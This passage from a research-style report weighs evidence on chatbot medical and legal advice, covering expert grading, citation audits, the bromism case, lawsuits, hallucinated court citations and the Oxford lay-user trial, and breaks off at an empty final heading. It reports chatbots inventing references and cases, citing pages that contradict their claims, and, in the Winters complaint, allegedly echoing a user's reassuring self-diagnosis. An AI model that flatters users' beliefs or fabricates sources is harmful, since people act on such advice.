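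In the two tests that used physicians' own questions, the kind of tool those physicians had chosen to ask scored best. People probably ask different tools different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the researchers behind NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. That can't be the whole explanation, since NOHARM's cases were tricky and the clinical tools still did best. The tools may also have changed between tests. Neither OpenEvidence nor UpToDate discloses which models it uses, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the model that uses them.

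Curated sources do not automatically make a tool better, though they may still help when the rest of the system is good. The results are also evidence against a strong version of the averaging claim, because clinicians in at least one blinded test preferred answers from models trained on mixed web text to those from tools with curated sources. However, these were doctors' questions in doctors' language, and a model trained on a mixture of sources would be expected to respond to expert wording with expert text. None of the three comparisons used a question like "my back has hurt for a month, should I see a chiropractor?"

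### Legal answers and law from the wrong place

Expert-graded tests of ordinary people's legal questions are smaller, and graders first need some agreement on what a good answer contains. Margaret Hagan, director of Stanford University's Legal Design Lab, has worked on such a standard. In *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (2023), she asked how good an answer people get when they bring a legal problem to a general AI platform. She had legal help experts evaluate the first set of criteria. The lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* groups the criteria into six categories: the kinds of content in the answer, its accuracy, its presentation, its freedom from bias, whether people use the tool in an informed way, and where the content comes from.

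Under the accuracy criteria, an answer should not misrepresent the applicable law, procedural details such as deadlines and eligibility rules, or the forms a person has to fill in. The last category of criteria is a proxy, because graders judge an answer by the organisation that provides it. This works for a legal aid website but less well for a chatbot, whose answer may combine text from a legal aid site and a law firm.

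A legal answer can accurately state a law that does not apply to the user. In 2024, academics at the Open University asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions typical of those the university's free legal clinic receives on family, employment, consumer and housing law. The first of the five common mistakes they list is using law from the wrong jurisdiction. All four products are now out of date, so the test is better evidence that the error happens than of how common it is today.

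A question such as "how much notice does my landlord have to give me?" doesn't indicate the country, so a model may apply whichever country's law is most common in its training text. A layperson may not realise that the answer varies by country, but a chatbot can avoid the problem by asking where the user lives.

The same thing can happen within a country. Georgia Appleseed, a legal advocacy group in the US state of Georgia, described four situations from parents to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and checked the 12 answers against Georgia law. The group's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* concludes that the problem is real. Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tester plans a larger study with more raters.

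The British consumer magazine Which? ran a broader test in November 2025. Its experts graded six AI tools' answers to 40 questions on subjects including law, money, health and travel. Overall scores ranged from 54% for Meta AI to 72% for Perplexity, according to The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026). The Star calls these the percentages of correct answers, but the scores also include ratings for relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so an accurate answer could lose marks for being hard to follow.

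TechRound, a British technology site, describes two of the legal errors in more detail. Asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overview all failed to mention that customers can leave without a penalty only if their provider has signed a voluntary code. Meta AI and the AI Overview implied that anyone could leave any contract free of charge. Asked about a builder's poor work, Gemini advised holding back money, which Which? warned could put the customer in breach of contract and weaken their case. In both examples, the advice would be right for some people, but the answers didn't specify which people.

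Even careful tests may overstate how well chatbots give legal help. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the best a model can do, because experts have already tidied the facts. People without lawyers tell rambling stories, bury the important fact or leave it out, and mix in folk beliefs about the law. Lou and Shin support their argument with a small experiment in which they degraded the questions in LEXam, a leading legal test. They want benchmarks that use such questions from the start.

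A tenant came to the University of Sussex's housing clinic with nine legal claims against her landlord, set out in confident, well-organised language that the clinic attributed partly to AI. The clinic found that the issues were real but that only one claim, about her deposit, was still feasible. This single case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the chatbot's errors rather than from information it wasn't given.

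Language may matter as well. For *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), professional lawyers graded answers to 50 legal questions in Bengali. They ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash second and Llama 3 70B last, while a language model acting as judge had ranked Gemini first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B were both old by the time the paper appeared.

People still quote a 2024 Stanford study of professional legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. AI Lawyer, a company that sells a legal chatbot, cites the study's finding that paid tools were wrong 17 to 33% of the time. Those tools searched legal databases, so the study was an early sign that trusted sources don't prevent errors in law. It is too old to be much use as a measure of the tools on sale in late 2026.

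### Which errors look like copied marketing

A few of these errors are what the averaging claim predicts. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) notes that some of the tools Which? tested linked users to unscrupulous tax-reclaim services. In the BMJ Open audit, chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often said that these were unproven, then listed acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets anyway. Some named clinics that sell alternative treatments and oppose chemotherapy, according to Health Tech World. Tiller blames a "both-sides approach" that treats journals and wellness blogs as equals. In both examples the seller benefits from the error, and a link to a particular firm probably came from a search. But no one counted these answers or traced where they came from.

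Marketing only partly explains the audit's results by subject. Answers about nutrition and athletic performance had the worst grades, and companies sell a great many supplements and training plans. But clinics also sell unproven stem-cell treatments directly to patients, and answers about stem cells were not clearly worse than average. Answers about cancer had some of the best grades, even though cancer has its own market in alternative cures. Developers may have worked harder on cancer and vaccines, where bad advice is notorious. The evidence on diet is also often weaker, which makes the correct answer harder to determine.

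Other errors don't resemble marketing. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 invented some of their references, up to half for ChatGPT and 58.3% for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Chatbots that apply the wrong country's law may well be copying whatever is most common, which would fit the averaging claim, but this error doesn't help law firms win clients. The advice about broadband contracts doesn't obviously help anyone sell anything either.

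Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, where models left out something the patient needed. These omissions are the most informative errors, because answers shaped by clinics' marketing would probably recommend too many tests and procedures. Some omissions could still come from marketing pages, which do leave out risks. But the cases in NOHARM are a weak test of marketing's influence, because they are difficult cases that family doctors send to specialists, and few clinics advertise to patients about those.

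Expert grading also tends to miss overselling. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to rate only medical harm, not cost. A needless scan could lose marks if it might harm the patient, but many recommendations that were only wasteful fell in the "uncertain" range, which never counts as harm. The BMJ Open experts asked what would happen if someone followed the advice without professional guidance, so advice to see a professional would rarely look problematic. Which? faulted Gemini for not suggesting legal advice about the builder, and that criticism may well have been right in that dispute. On any of these scales, a chatbot that told everyone with a scratched bumper to hire a lawyer would probably lose few marks. To catch overselling, graders would need cases where experts agree that the person doesn't need the service, and would have to mark down any answer that tells them to buy it.

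## What audits of cited sources show

Many chatbots now link to the sources for their answers, so researchers can count how many of those pages belong to sellers. Grading the answers alone tends to miss this. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a clinic's claims even if its training data contained no marketing.

### From a question to a list of links

The system first decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the question into one or more search queries and gets a ranked list of pages. It selects some of them, gives their text to the model, and attaches links to the answer the model writes. A seller's page therefore reaches the model only if it ranks well enough for the system to find it and the system then selects it.

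The sites an AI summary cites can differ a good deal from the top search results. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, come from a version of its Gemini model that works alongside the ordinary ranking system. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and found that almost 30% of the sites the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

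Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, sent 380 mental health questions to gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a search tool available. The model searched the web for only half of them and answered the rest from its training, still at some length. Adding "List your sources" to a question raised how often it searched from 12% to 88%. Two people with the same question could therefore get answers based on quite different material.

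### Stem-cell clinics among the links

The clearest count of sellers comes from a study led by Jeremy Snyder, a health scientist at Simon Fraser University, and described in the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The team asked six chatbots about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran the queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links.

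Nearly 1,200 of the links, or 23.4%, went to businesses that sell treatments to consumers. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and governments and other public institutions 3.7%. The sellers' share varied widely between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit sellers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
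| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The simple average of these six figures is about 20%, lower than the 23.4% for all the links together, so the chatbots that relied more on sellers must also have tended to give more links.

About 200 of the for-profit links (17.3%) led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism, and not stem cells. None of the questions mentioned that therapy. The researchers believe the clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in searches by parents of autistic children. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the motive, and a page written to attract those parents could still warn them against stem cells. Leaving these clinics out lowers the sellers' share of all links to about 19%.

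Snyder's team chose conditions for which clinics are known to market unproven treatments, so these figures don't describe health questions in general. The team also counted links rather than grading the answers. A chatbot can link to a clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven, or oversell a treatment while linking only to journals. In the BMJ Open audit, experts' grades for answers about stem cells were not clearly below average. That audit used different questions and mostly different chatbot versions, but its result is still a reason not to read "53% of links" as "53% bad advice".

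In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, the stem cell blog The Niche complained that the summaries drew on the websites of unproven clinics more often than not (*Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far*, 2024). It gave three examples but no count.

### Other health questions, and law

Sellers of treatment are harder to pick out in citations on mental health. Nguyen and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 20 questions in English in June and July 2026. Commercial health sites and government sites each supplied 22.6% of the citations, and academic sources supplied 21.6%. The commercial share is very close to the one for stem cells, but the category is much broader. It includes drug companies, private practices, and publishers such as WebMD, which explain treatments without providing them.

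The types of sources cited depended on the question. For questions about whether a treatment works, 57% of the citations were academic. For questions about medication, a third were to commercial sites, mainly ones such as drugs.com and GoodRx. Medication is also probably the subject where companies have the most to gain.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's summaries with its ordinary results for 3,611 questions from HealthBench. The summaries cited fewer than half of the pages in the top five results. They also cited more commercial publishers and fewer hospitals and public health services.

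| Site | Share of summaries' citations | Share of top five results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| UK National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the summaries. Those with citations had 8.5 citations on average, so they would have included pages ranked below the top five even if Gemini had chosen pages exactly as the search engine does. The cited pages scored lower on four of six standard measures of credibility, but the differences were small. But for trending searches on 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in summaries were more credible than the others on the first page. Xu's team rated whole sites, while Agnoli's team rated individual pages, and most of the searches Xu's team studied were not about health.

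*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Health and wellness sites dominated the sources of both the AI summaries and the featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page directly. The snippets linked to business and shopping sites more often than the summaries did.

The results look worse for dietary supplements. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* tested an older version of Microsoft's Copilot with three modes. Copilot cited many unverified websites, and only 179 of its 540 answers on whether a supplement worked matched the evidence. Two modes called supplements effective almost half the time. The "creative" mode did so in 29% of answers and expressed uncertainty more often, but it was not significantly more accurate. Some of the errors may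 have come from the websites, but the accuracy figures don't separate those from the model's own mistakes.

An audit that counted only businesses would miss some promoters. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) covers a test by the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group. Five AI search tools routinely sent people who asked about reversing an abortion pill to an anti-abortion helpline that promotes an unproven and potentially dangerous treatment. An audit like Snyder's might well have classified that helpline as a community organisation.

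None of these audits counts law firms' pages or lawyer directories. Sellers may be more common among legal links than medical ones, because the National Institutes of Health alone supplied an eighth of the summaries' health citations, and a tenant with a deposit dispute in one American state has no public source on that scale, although courts and legal aid groups publish guides. Which? also found chatbots linking to dubious tax-reclaim firms. A count of legal sources would need careful categories, because FindLaw and Justia also run directories that help lawyers find clients.

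### Why the products differ so much

Chatbots in the stem-cell study linked to sellers at rates as different as 53% and 0.8%. All six could draw on the same web, so their rates should have been similar if they simply passed on whatever was most common there. If the team divided the queries evenly, each chatbot answered about 90, too many for chance to explain the gap. The gap must come from how each product searches and which results it keeps.

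Nguyen and colleagues found large differences even within one company when they repeated their mental health questions through the interfaces that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell to software developers. The table shows the share of English-language citations that went to commercial health sites.

| Company | Free consumer product | Model for developers, with search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22.7% | 0.0% |
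| Google | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The companies don't disclose which models run their free products, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the search system around them. OpenAI's zero also came with a narrow range of sources. The developer model cited only 21 different sites in English, compared with 641 for ChatGPT, and 71% of its citations went to government sources. Such a short list may work for "What are the signs of depression?" but fail on a rare disease or a local by-law.

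Users had much less influence over the sources than the companies did. Adding "List your sources" to a prompt reduced the commercial share of sources by 6 percentage points in the developer versions but increased it by 1.6 points in the consumer products.

Companies can choose which sources their chatbots use, although some may never have considered clinics and may have just inherited the results of whichever search index they use. In the stem-cell study, four of the six chatbots took less than a quarter of their links from sellers, and three took 8% or less, so chatbots don't have to depend heavily on sellers. Taking few links from sellers doesn't guarantee good advice, though, since a university's press release can also exaggerate what stem cells do.

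### Writing for chatbots

If chatbots determine which pages people see, sellers have a reason to write pages that chatbots will select. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, and much of it is ordinary search engine optimisation. The autism clinics' pages on stem cells needed no special technique to reach a chatbot if they already ranked well in searches for the right words.

Many pages that chatbots cite are labelled for software but give readers little help in assessing them. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined health pages that ChatGPT had cited. About 74% contained schema markup, hidden code that tells search engines what a page contains, such as a list of questions and answers. Yet 65% named no author, 61% listed no references and 70% had no statement of medical review. The sites had a high median score, 89, for "domain authority", a link-based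 measure that marketers use to predict search rankings.

These figures can't show that markup makes chatbots more likely to cite a page, because large, well-linked sites tend to use markup anyway, and the figures cover only pages that ChatGPT cited, not similar pages that it didn't. A proper test would add markup to some pages at random and compare how often chatbots cite pages with and without it. A marketing agency's before-and-after figures are weaker evidence, since the chatbots also change from month to month.

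Some odd errors suggest that matching words can be enough to get a page into an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that a question about anxiety medication led to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A question in Hindi about diagnosing depression brought up Broadway tickets for *Hamilton*, presumably because doctors use the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by registering names similar to those of trusted institutions, though they found no misleading health content of that kind in their data.

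### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

An answer can cite a good source and still misrepresent it. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports one researcher's search for a gallstone diet after a visit to the emergency room. Google's summary described a diet that would supposedly clear the stones and cited a Mayo Clinic article that called the remedy ineffective and risky. An audit that sorts links by publisher would have counted this as a citation to a reputable hospital.

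Agnoli and colleagues tested how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They used a classifier, a model trained to compare claims with documents, to check each paragraph or bullet point in Google's health summaries against the pages cited for it. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. In one unsupported statement, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

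The classifier was too strict. People also checked 100 of the statements, and the classifier recognised 76.1% of those they considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula uses these rates to correct the estimate:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. Another fifth of the summaries' content was factual claims with no citation.

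Xu and colleagues found much stronger support for claims in summaries of trending searches. They split the summaries into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0%: 4.1% conflicted with the source, and 7.0% were not addressed in the source text they retrieved. Differences between the studies may partly explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues used generally simpler searches and checked claims differently, and a small claim is easier to support than a whole paragraph. The longer questions in the health study explain little of it, because the uncorrected support rate there was still only 49.9% for questions of up to 44 words. For health, cited sources probably support roughly half to two thirds of the content, though this estimate could be well off.

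Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against HealthBench's criteria and found almost no correlation (0.01) between a summary's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Where physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim.

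One possible explanation is that Gemini answers mostly from what it learned in training, and the system then looks for pages that seem to match. Another is that the pages themselves are incomplete or out of date, so following them closely doesn't help. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct, and this affects how to interpret any count of links. If the system adds links after writing the answer, a linked clinic page may have had no effect on the advice, and an answer that links only to hospitals may still repeat marketing text from the training data.

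## What case reports and court records show

Case reports and court records start with a person who was harmed or a filing that a judge rejected, whereas audits of answers and links don't track what people do with the advice. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes show how it happened, but it can't show how often it happens. The conversation with the chatbot is often the worst-documented part of the case.

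### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known medical case. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He stayed for three weeks and recovered.

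The patient's blood test showed far too much chloride, but his other results didn't fit a real excess. The usual laboratory method can register bromide, a chemically similar ion, as chloride. A separate test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range.

As he improved, the man said he had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him, and had been surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

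The physicians could confirm the man's poisoning but not his conversation with ChatGPT, because they never had access to the chat log. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may well have seen a similar answer. But bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, and the physicians thought he had probably read about another use, such as cleaning.

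Some retellings claim more than the published case report does. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states two things as fact that the report does not: that the chatbot suggested the swap, and that the physicians had asked it about removing chloride from the diet.

The case is poor evidence for the averaging claim, since hardly any web page recommends seasoning food with sodium bromide. Missing context is a likelier explanation. "Chloride" is a chemist's word, and in a source mixture it would give more weight to text about chemistry than about food. Wording from the wrong field may have made the advice worse here, whereas expert wording improved it in the invented crash example. This explanation is speculative because nobody has published what the man typed.

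For the same reason, Illingworth could only approximate the man's question when he retested four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the advice, and he thought their answers were good, but he described the gaps in them as invisible.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Unlike in the bromide case, the chat messages are part of the record in a lawsuit filed in July 2026. The *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a Florida man who asked GPT-4o about odd twinges and a tender groin, and whether he should go to hospital. According to his lawyers, the model put the tenderness down to his sensitive gut and pelvic floor and called it "not something dangerous". He had a life-threatening emergency hours later. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recounts another exchange, in which he said his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital and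 ChatGPT replied that most people wouldn't understand recalibrating his nervous system at home.

The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI responded that its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. It had also pointed to its terms when asked about the bromide case, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

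Quoted messages are better evidence than a patient's memory, but the man's lawyers chose which ones to quote, and their allegations remain unproven. If the quotations are representative, the model's error seems to have been agreeing with the man's own explanation of his symptoms. That doesn't resemble marketing, since a clinic's page would more likely have urged him to book an appointment.

Florida alleged in June 2026 that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight US states made the same allegation when they sued OpenAI on October 14, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains. Medical advice is one of their examples, alongside suicide, violence, delusions and poor tax advice. A court could therefore decide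 these cases without determining how often ChatGPT's medical advice is wrong.

Bernard and Hendrix note that the states in the eight suits share counsel and that large passages are identical, so the suits aren't independent investigations. Iowa also relies partly on earlier private suits, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). In one of those, parents say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe, so a count of lawsuits could include his death several times.

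OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). In a longer version of the statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and promised more safeguards. Both versions are mostly about young users and don't directly answer the allegation about medical advice.

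### Invented cases in court filings

Law has better records, because court decisions are usually public. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had made up. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed (*AI Hallucination Cases*). The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British count had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

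Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Of the 587 lawyers' entries, 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including opponents' legal fees as well as fines. A professional sanction is recorded in 116 entries, and others end in a warning or an order to explain.

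Courts can impose much harsher penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A Florida court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred the matter to the bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another lawyer had to leave an insurance case and pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

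Covering up the error tends to make matters worse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. Courts can also penalize people without lawyers. In a Maine case that Charlotin lists, the court dismissed the litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees.

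Court cases invented by chatbots don't support the averaging claim, because no popular page contained them. Using a specialist tool doesn't prevent them. Of the 117 entries involving lawyers that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

The problem may be easing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models. He is probably right, but the recent figures will grow as he finds more decisions. The database gained 150 cases between October 10 and late November, so at least 33 of the added cases must date from before October.

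Errors may also be getting harder to catch. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so checking only that they existed would not have revealed the problem.

### Popular but false legal theories

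Filings that repeat a popular but false legal theory would be better evidence for the averaging claim. One such theory holds that a borrower owes nothing because the bank created the loan out of thin air. American courts have rejected it many times, but it still circulates online. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Spencer Lee, 2026) covers a wave of mortgage suits by people without lawyers. Attorneys say these suits contain "debunked arguments" as well as fabricated citations.

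We would expect this if the averaging claim were true, but people filed such arguments long before chatbots existed. Someone who already believes a theory may ask a chatbot to turn it into a complaint, in which case the error came from the user. Even if the chatbot raised the theory first, the user's wording may have steered it towards text by other believers. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without the chat logs.

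Charlotin's database is little help here, because it mainly records fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented sources. It would probably omit a filing that argued a popular false theory with genuine citations. A judge can look up whether a case exists, but can't easily tell whether a bad argument came from a chatbot, a website or a neighbour.

Overselling is even less likely to leave a record. If a chatbot persuades someone to hire a lawyer for a scratched bumper, the person pays the bill and may never learn that they didn't need one. A doctor has little reason to write up an unnecessary operation that went well. Case reports and court records are therefore a poor place to look for the kind of bad advice that the averaging claim is mainly about, and the absence of such advice from them is only weak evidence that it is rare.

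### Why the records don't give rates

*ChatGPT Health* (Trett and Wood, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, that would be 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. The few published cases are compatible with that rate or a far lower one. A case reaches a journal only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the doctor thinks it mattered, and the story is unusual enough to publish. Bromide poisoning is rare and has a distinctive blood test, so it attracts much more attention than would a cancer diagnosed three months late because a chatbot was mildly reassuring.

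The volume of use also makes coincidences likely. Good doctors sometimes reassure people who turn out to be seriously ill, and an equally careful chatbot would do the same. With 230 million people asking every week, some would have an emergency within hours of asking. To measure how much harm chatbots cause, researchers would need to know what happens to similar people who don't use one, many of whom don't see a doctor either. The OpenAI figure counts people rather than answers, so even a complete list of injuries wouldn't give the risk of following a particular piece of advice.

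In law, too, Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That may be a fair judgement about courts, where the other side has every reason to check citations, but nobody does the same for a letter to a landlord or a decision not to sue.

Benefits are recorded even less often. A person who goes to hospital in time on a chatbot's advice looks like any other patient, and a judge has no reason to mention AI when a citation is correct. The best-known success comes from a 2023 story on the American television programme *Today*, about a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother typed details from his MRI report into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, and a neurosurgeon confirmed it. As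 in the bromide case, doctors established the diagnosis, but nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. A parent whose child's next doctor dismissed a wrong suggestion from ChatGPT would have had no story to take to a television programme.

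## Can lay users tell good advice from bad?

The last part of the averaging claim is that someone without expertise won't notice when a chatbot's answer is bad. People who spot bad advice and ignore it leave no record, so case reports can't test this. Researchers can test it in experiments by deciding in advance which answers are right and then seeing which ones laypeople accept. Ideally, people would show appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

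### The Oxford trial

The best-known experiment is a University of Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about an imagined illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

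Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that led them to it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

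When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models on average named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* Bean and colleagues describe chatbot users in their abstract as "no better" than the control group on both measures. This understates the control group's advantage in naming a relevant condition, where its odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

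All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Chatbot users didn't rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did, so there was no sign in the trial that chatbots led people towards unnecessary care. But participants chose a level of care rather than deciding whether to buy a particular treatment, so the result is only weak evidence about marketing.

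### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened before the chatbots suggested anything useful. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, and how often one came up in conversations with participants.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
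| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

To find out why, the team read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

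More of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. About half of the participants who were shown one did not include any relevant condition in their final answer.

Comparing the chatbots' suggestions with the participants' final lists measures filtering more directly. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were on the doctors' list. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the doctors' list. This is only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random, which would be right about 34% of the time. Someone who could always recognise a correct suggestion would keep only the correct ones.

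This comparison starts from what the chatbot suggested. The suggestions would be worse if a participant left out a symptom or the model was weak, but a good judge could still pick the best of them. The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, by contrast, combines poor filtering with poor descriptions of the symptoms and the models' errors.

The 95% intervals for the two percentages, 32.3–35.9% and 36.3–41.4%, don't overlap, so participants probably had some ability to filter the suggestions. The measure is imperfect because participants could add conditions they had thought of themselves, and a condition missing from the doctors' list wasn't necessarily a bad suggestion. Participants also received £2.25 to imagine being ill, whereas someone with a real headache might read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

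The transcripts and comments give some idea of how people chose. Two participants seem to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes despite having no medical training.

The usual chatbot tests would have missed these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on each scenario did not predict how real people did.

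### Judging a finished answer

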